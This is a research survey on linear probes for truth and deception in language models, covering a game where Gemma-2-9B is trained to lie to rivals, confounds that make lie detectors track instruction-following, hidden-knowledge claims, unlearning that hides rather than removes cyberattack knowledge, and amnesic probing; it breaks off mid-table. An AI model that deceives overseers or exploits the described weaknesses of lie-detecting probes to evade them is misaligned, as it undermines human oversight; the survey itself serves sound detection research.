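A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could detect either whether a sentence is true or whether it would be true without any "not". These two properties match on every training example and differ on every negated sentence. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines the same kind of ambiguity in models that deceive.

In the game used in Jayabahu's experiments, a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, in its prompt, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell the truth if the speaker is an ally and give the opposite bit if the speaker is a rival.

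| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials, where the model is honest. On these trials, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a probe for the prescribed answer would get identical training data and end up with identical weights. The researcher therefore can't tell from the training data, or from a test on more ally trials, which of the two the probe measures.

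On rival trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so any pair the probe ranks correctly for one is ranked wrongly for the other, and its two AUROCs always add up to one. Suppose two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a secret bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The probe ranks one of the four pairs correctly as a detector of the secret bit, for an AUROC of 0.25, and the other three correctly as a detector of the prescribed answer, for an AUROC of 0.75. An AUROC near zero for truth on deceptive trials may therefore mean that the model has stopped representing the truth in the expected way, or only that the probe was tracking the prescribed answer all along.

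Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for honesty to allies and deception of rivals, until it deceived rivals on every trial. The model answered with one of two letters, and which letter meant 0 and which meant 1 was reassigned in each prompt so that a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs, meaning they ranked the two values almost exactly backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe cannot work out the true bit from the prescribed answer and the speaker's role alone, just as it cannot tell whether two coin tosses match, so the activations must have contained something more directly related to the bit.

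Separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. Jayabahu trained the mixed probes on about 700 examples and the ally probes on about 350, and did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Training the mixed probes also required correctly labelled rival trials, which an overseer would not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

The more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B with an instruction to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could detect a stated bit by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model deceived reliably in this version, so the probe still hasn't been tested on a model that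 consistently deceives about a truth it had to infer.

Some probes fitted to ally trials still detected the true bit on rival trials, scoring 0.815 and 0.969 in two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. The labels are consistent with more than one property, so which one a probe picks up depends on the model's activations and the fitting procedure.

The same ambiguity can make a model's representations seem to change when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe to the ally trials for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, fitted under another wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new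 probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, even though both classified every ally trial correctly.

Freezing a probe is not always better than fitting a new one. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted to stated bits to inferred ones, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both figures before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Falsehoods told in character

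Jayabahu's game deliberately includes one confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for confounds in eight published linear probes for truth, lying or deception. They had three models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. After human review, they had 8,916 responses. They defined a model's default belief as what it reliably says as the assistant when it has no reason to lie, and they counted any answer that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if it fits the character. Such an answer could reasonably be called acting instead, but they chose the definition for safety reasons, since a user who reads the falsehood can come to the same harm either way.

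Most probes did fairly well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But a probe could then separate true answers from false ones using only the system prompt, the opening instruction that sets up the character, because every false answer followed a character's prompt and every true answer followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both answers after the character's prompt.

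They also built three datasets in which truth runs against a suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, and a scoring rule rewards them, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt gives the character a private false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", without telling the model to voice it.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, and the wrong answer, "[11]", has the right ones.

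The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for the earlier probes because the researchers tested one of them in two versions.

| Training data of the probe | Own prompt | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
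| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Scenes in which a character has a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
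| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Improved probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe that uses answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 once both answers followed the same prompt, so its first score is weak evidence that it detects truth. On the compliance test, eight of the nine rows are below 0.4. The exception is a probe that scored 0.956 but ranked cases backwards on two of the other tests, so its high score is weak evidence that it works. The low scores are probably because chat models learn honesty as one instruction among many, so a probe trained on ordinary lies can end up detecting broken instructions instead of falsehood.

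The improved probe is an ordinary logistic regression with different training data. Von Klinski and colleagues used true and false statements about cities, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, in affirmative and negated form. They added questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer, for instance by telling the model always to say "No" when the correct answer was "Yes". On these questions the false answer followed the instructions and the model gave it over 99% of the probability, so the probe could not learn to detect either obedience or likelihood in place of truth.

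Its perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data around those confounds. Its score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or physicians. But being told to play a flat-earther is fairly similar to being told to answer wrongly, and other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with a shared prompt, so something other than those confounds must have lowered its score.

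### Recalling an association and recalling a fact

In those tests, the model could give the right answer when it played the assistant. A truth probe faces a different confound when a model makes an honest mistake. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can use that association to say correctly that he studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. For a person it knows nothing about, it may just produce a plausible city.

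Cheang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 12,293 factual prompts and sorted its wrong answers by how much each depended on the name of the prompt's subject. They blocked the attention steps that carry information from the name to later tokens and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. They counted a wrong answer as associated with the subject if its shift exceeded the average for correct answers. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

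Probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, depending on which internal numbers they read, but managed only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. The probability the model assigned to its answer did no better than guessing on associated errors (0.49). Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. With an AUROC of 0.69, the states may still carry some information about truth, and the sorting selects errors that resemble correct answers in their use of attention. But a detector tested mostly on obscure names will score well and then miss errors about famous people, because associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% about the most popular.

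Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors.

These results count against using such probes to detect truth, but less against using them to find out what the model believes. If Llama takes Obama to have been born in Chicago, a faithful probe of its beliefs should mark that statement as true. But researchers train these probes with their own labels, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that nobody can usually say what a given model has learned. They also point out that a probe with two outcomes must call every statement true or false, even one about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their probe has a third outcome, "neither", and across 16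 models they found a signal for it that was distinct from both truth and falsehood.

### Directions of varying generality

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures don't show that models lack a general representation of truth. It proposes that activations contain some directions that mark truth across many subjects, some that mark it in a single subject, and others in between. A probe trained on one subject would pick up a mixture of these, so it may transfer badly even though a general direction exists.

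One study trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they largely failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction. Probes trained on this second kind tended to rank false ordinary statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. This is another case of the compliance confound, in which a probe tracks whether the model is following its instructions instead of whether a statement is true.

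However, one probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. This shows that a single weighted sum can fit all the kinds of lie in the training data. Ying and colleagues take it as proof that general directions exist, but with 8,192 weights the sum could combine several narrower features, and it may not work on a new kind of lie. They also warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception.

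They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe will transfer. For a probe with weights $w_A$ and one trained on the test domain with weights $w_B$, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, against 56% for the ordinary angle between the probes. The ordinary angle gives equal weight to thousands of directions in which the activations barely vary, so two probes can look unrelated and still make the same predictions. But the new measure is mathematically the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of them is accurate there, it is no great surprise that a probe which agrees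 with it is accurate too.

The best evidence that both shared and domain-specific directions exist comes from deleting the shared ones. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each still separated true from false in every domain. After deleting the shared directions, they trained probes on single domains. These probes worked well in their own domain but fell towards chance in others.

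The general direction did not seem to make the model more truthful. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along it, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones on factual questions fell slightly, while most of the domain-specific directions raised it. The effects were small, and directions learned from facts have an advantage on factual questions. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect what the model says.

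## Claims that models know more than they say

Some probes give better answers than the model whose activations they read, as Burns and colleagues found with UnifiedQA. Many researchers have concluded from such results that language models know more than they say. If they are right, tests of a model's outputs miss knowledge that an overseer would want to find. But a probe may also do better because it learned from labelled examples, because the wording of an answer reveals whether it is right, or because the researcher compared it with a poor measure of the model's outputs.

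### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The most careful version of the claim comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They collect many possible answers to a question, score each one using information from the model, and count how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S(a)$ the score of answer $a$, the model's knowledge of the fact is

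$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. $K$ is close to an AUROC for a single question. This is stricter than an AUROC for a whole dataset, which a probe can raise just by detecting which questions are easy for the model. Because all the answers to a question concern the same subject, $K$ also gives some protection against the confound that Cheang and colleagues found, in which a probe detects whether a model is recalling something about the subject.

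An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to output tokens, while an internal score can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusts this probability for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the label "correct" as opposed to "incorrect" when shown the question and a proposed answer. Their internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activation after it has processed the question and the answer.

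One of their questions to Gemma-2-9B was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows both correct answers and three of the four wrong ones.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
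| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. When the score is the model's probability of generating the answer, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", while "Volvo Buses" scores lowest of all, so $K$ is 2/6, or 0.33. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW" and "BMW engines" but ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines", so $K$ is 3/6, or 0.5. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its $K$ is 1. But it gives every answer a score below 0.5, so it would label all five as wrong if it classified them one at a time.

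The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used another language model to grade them. If the listed correct answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and chose questions that the model usually got right. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

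The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its $K$ was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50), with a gap of 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. P(True) was always the best external score, and it accounts for much of Llama's small gap, because the probe beat the other two external scores by considerably more. The amount of hidden knowledge therefore depends on how researchers question the model.

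For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The most surprising result is that, for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once. The figure falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1%. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so luck would rarely produce such a ranking.

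Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the listed correct answer.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of such a gap can be found only with access to activations. They made 1,200 trials from 600 short logical arguments. Half the trials ended with the valid conclusion and half with an invalid version of it, which usually differed by a negation. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on kinds of argument that were not in its training data, had an AUROC of 0.964. From these results, the model appears to know much more than its answers show.

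But the model's own output scores already contained most of this information. The logit margin is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers just before the model picks one:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

When a model must choose between YES and NO, it answers YES if the margin $m$ is above zero. Without any probe or training, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887. However, it was above zero on every trial and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. For example, if the margin is 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one, the model answers YES to both, but a cut-off of 2.9 would separate them.

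Villuri and colleagues fitted one such cut-off, always testing it on a kind of argument they had not used to fit it. The cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting it at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. They left the ranking of the trials largely unchanged, so they helped mainly by moving the average margin to zero.

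Before the model went through training that rewards agreeable answers, it already had a large offset and answered YES almost every time, so this training is probably not the source of the constant YES.

Larger models had much less of this problem:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
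| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the mid-sized model's, partly because 113 of the largest model's 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe gave the right answer 63.4% of the time.

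Some of the probe's success had little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the smallest model still had an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusion was instead a sensible sentence with two roles swapped, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model therefore did compute something about whether the conclusion followed, but the headline figure overstates how much.

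### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to sort cases in which a model's answers carry no information. If the margin ranks the trials well, the model is miscalibrated, and a better cut-off or prompt can repair its answers. If the probe ranks them well but the margin does not, the knowledge is concealed, and recovering it requires access to the activations. If neither does, the knowledge is absent, though only in the sense that a linear probe finds no usable information. Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a small concealed remainder.

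To check that their method could also return a null result, they described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the correct endpoint of some other path, so the position alone gave no clue. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, a larger gap than any in the table above. The finding that little is concealed may therefore not extend far beyond the logic task.

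### Clues in the answer itself

In these tasks the model answers with a single word, but claims of hidden knowledge more often concern answers that a model writes in its own words. The text of such an answer may itself show whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues tested this by asking models to write the logical conclusions themselves, then comparing probes with a simple classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format.

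When correctness was judged by matching keywords, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful labels from two language models, the classifier had 0.947 and the probe 0.818 for the 4B model. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a reader can see without looking at activations. A probe may still detect something more here, but its score alone cannot show that it does.

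A bad cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers to a question, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged. They had also, in effect, already tested the logit margin, because P(True) compares the probabilities of two labels and so rises and falls with the margin between them. The probe still ranked answers better than P(True) did. Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their experiments support this for checking logical conclusions, but not for recalling facts.

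The objection about visible features is more serious. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on correct answers that exactly matched the wording in a database, and on wrong answers sampled at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The probe could have learned to score neat, database-style names higher. The correct answers they later added by hand came from the same database, so this bias could have inflated the 9% figure in particular. The candidates were mostly short names of the right kind, which leave fewer clues than half-finished sentences. Still, a classifier given only the text of the answers would have tested for this bias directly, and Villuri and colleagues list that control among the steps missing from earlier work.

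The paper's definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the paper tested only three. Another prompt, or a few worked examples, might have improved P(True). The 40% figure is therefore good evidence that the probe beat those three scores, and weaker evidence that no external score could have matched it.

### Other gaps between probes and answers

Earlier work had already found that when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model is not necessarily hiding anything. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the direct answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three sets of questions, by anywhere from under one point to more than 20. But on only one set was the probe often confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. Much of the probes' advantage came from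 better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. Calibration involves more than having the cut-off in the right place.

The comparison was also uneven, because only the probes had learned from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two of the three sets and 1.7 points lower on the third. Gekhman and colleagues also used no such training for their external scores.

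Labelled examples may also explain part of the gap on multiple-choice tests. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes to pick the right option from the activations of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes beat the models' own answers by about 20 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by up to 29 on BBQ, a test of social bias. On tests of science and medical knowledge, the difference between the probes and the models' answers was close to zero.

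"Undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. A probe trained on these questions can learn to choose it more often. Some of the probe's advantage over the model's own answers may come from correcting a bias against this option, in which case the gap would largely reflect miscalibration. Park and colleagues instead suggest that models override what they know because they prefer to give a definite answer. Correcting the model's option scores for how often each option is right, and then comparing them with the probe, would help separate the two explanations.

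Sometimes the gap depends on the form of the question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used 80 questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, as in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes on eight models recovered the answer the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time. But when Qwen2.5-7B chose between two causal directions labelled A and B, it was right 98.8% of the time.

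Recalibrating the yes-or-no probabilities did not close this gap, so simple miscalibration does not explain it. The gap also does not count as hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, because one kind of output revealed the answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the format of the questions. Lettered options are not always better, either. In one of Villuri and colleagues' tests, replacing YES and NO with arbitrary letters gave Qwen3-4B's margin an AUROC of 0.03, an almost complete reversal of the correct ranking.

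Failures to recall a fact may be closer to real concealment. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions where the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top prediction. They tested whether the model's middle layers still ranked that token above the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same kind. Across eight models, a trained probe found the right token in 27% to 31% of these failures. A control probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among nine answers.

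That is evidence that some of the missing answers were decodable, but the methods often differed on which ones. The trained probe and two versions of the lens described earlier all agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. In most failures, the models' average activations favoured the wrong token. This bias was related to how common the tokens were, but removing the direction linked to frequency put the right token first in at most 5.4% of cases.

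Ruscio and Thompson then pushed the final activation towards the correct token, as strongly as in the model's successful answers. This ranked the token first in 83% to 92% of failures, but it tended to work less often when a reader had already found the answer in the middle layers. Only 30% to 38% of the complete answers were correct. So even when a probe can read an answer, the model may not have been about to give it.

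In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes on five model variants detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, but the same probes could not predict which errors would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Detecting an error in an earlier step does not require having the right final answer, so this result does not show that the models knew the answer and failed to give it.

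### When output tests understate knowledge

Models sometimes give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In preliminary work, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Turning down a single internal feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%.

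The plain version of the questions is enough to show that the model knows the answers, but it is less clear what the model does under the harmful framing. An accuracy near 50% could mean that it withholds the answer about half the time, or that it loses track of the answer and guesses. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found that the refusal feature stops certain attention heads from attending to the correct option, which fits guessing somewhat better than deliberately choosing the wrong answer.

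Output tests can also make it look as if a model has lost knowledge that it still has. Unlearning is training that aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to attack computer systems, and developers often check the result with exam questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained this way. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

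Some of the figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On cybersecurity questions with four lettered options, some of the models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

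This test needs only output probabilities, so in Gekhman and colleagues' terms the knowledge was not hidden. The exam had used a poor external score. Reading the models' internals helped explain why the exam failed. Some methods, including those that looked most successful on the exam, had made text about cybersecurity trigger a disruption of the model's later computation. Others suppressed the answer in the last layers, after the model seemed to have worked it out.

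In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, the individual units of the MLPs, to their old values moved some suppressed answers back into first place. So few neurons probably could not store the answers to many different questions, which suggests that the rest of the network still held them, although resetting neurons could in principle put deleted facts back. For two other methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

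The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may retain it in a form that this test also misses. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly describes a model that seemed to have forgotten information until researchers changed the questions. A more demanding check is to retrain the model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others that cannot be inferred from them. 凤凰网 reports that when Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024, accuracy on the other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

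## Information that is present but not used

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a simple model reads short biographies and answers whether each person is a surgeon or a nurse. Its activation has two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women, so a male surgeon might get (3, 4). The model answers "surgeon" when the first number is above zero and "nurse" otherwise. A probe for gender can use the second number and be right every time, but setting that number to zero changes none of the model's answers.

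The same can happen in longer activations. Let the output score be $u \cdot h$, and let $w$ be the direction that a probe found, scaled to length one. To delete that direction from an activation, we subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This changes the output score by $-(w \cdot h)(u \cdot w)$. The probe's accuracy depends only on how well $w \cdot h$ separates the two groups. The effect on the output also depends on $u \cdot w$, which is zero in the example because $u = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$ are perpendicular. Real models have many more layers in place of a single $u$, but a probe's training doesn't use those either.

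### Properties that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help these encoders choose an answer. They trained other encoders on the same number of ordinary pairs.

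The researchers then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences in the past and present. With one encoder design, the probes scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training (guessing would score 50%). Across four designs and three properties (tense, and whether the subject and the object were singular), training that made a property unnecessary lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the key words in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data.

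Much of the information came from the encoders' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When encoders of the same design started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, whether the encoder's own task had needed tense made little difference to accuracy.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect pure noise. Their encoders judged whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but probes still detected it well above chance. The probes did worse on encoders with shorter activations, so models may keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it. These encoders were much simpler than current language models, but leftover information is probably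 common in current models too, since whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

### Deleting a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test of whether a model uses a property. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the probe's directions with the formula above. A property with several labels has one direction for each.
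3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too, until no linear probe does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the model and measure how much its output changes.

Any large edit can harm a model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

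| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct, random deletion | Words correct, targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
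| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries behave like gender in the two-number example. Probes found them fairly easily, but deleting them did no harm. Part of speech with 12 labels is the clearest case of a property that mattered, since deleting it lowered performance by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by under five. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence that they mattered, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage.

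Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero (0.085, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can detect accurately.

In the test above, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, deleting part-of-speech information (12 labels) lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Deleting phrase boundaries from the middle layers had some effect, so BERT may use them there and keep them in later layers without using them. A claim that a model does not use a property therefore applies only to the layer that the researcher edited.

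### What else a deletion removes

Elazar and colleagues warned that their probes might rely on features that are merely correlated with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, 2022) showed that a probe can do this even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, and that the test can then give the wrong answer.

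Suppose that 80% of the biographies in the earlier example fit the stereotype of male surgeons and female nurses. The other 20% mention gender more often, so their second number is larger. The model still uses only the first number.

| Biography | Share | Activation | Original score | Score after deleting the probe's direction | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
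| Female nurse | 40% | (−3, −4) | −3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | (3, −12) | 3 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Male nurse | 10% | (−3, 12) | −3 | −7.7 | −4.8 |

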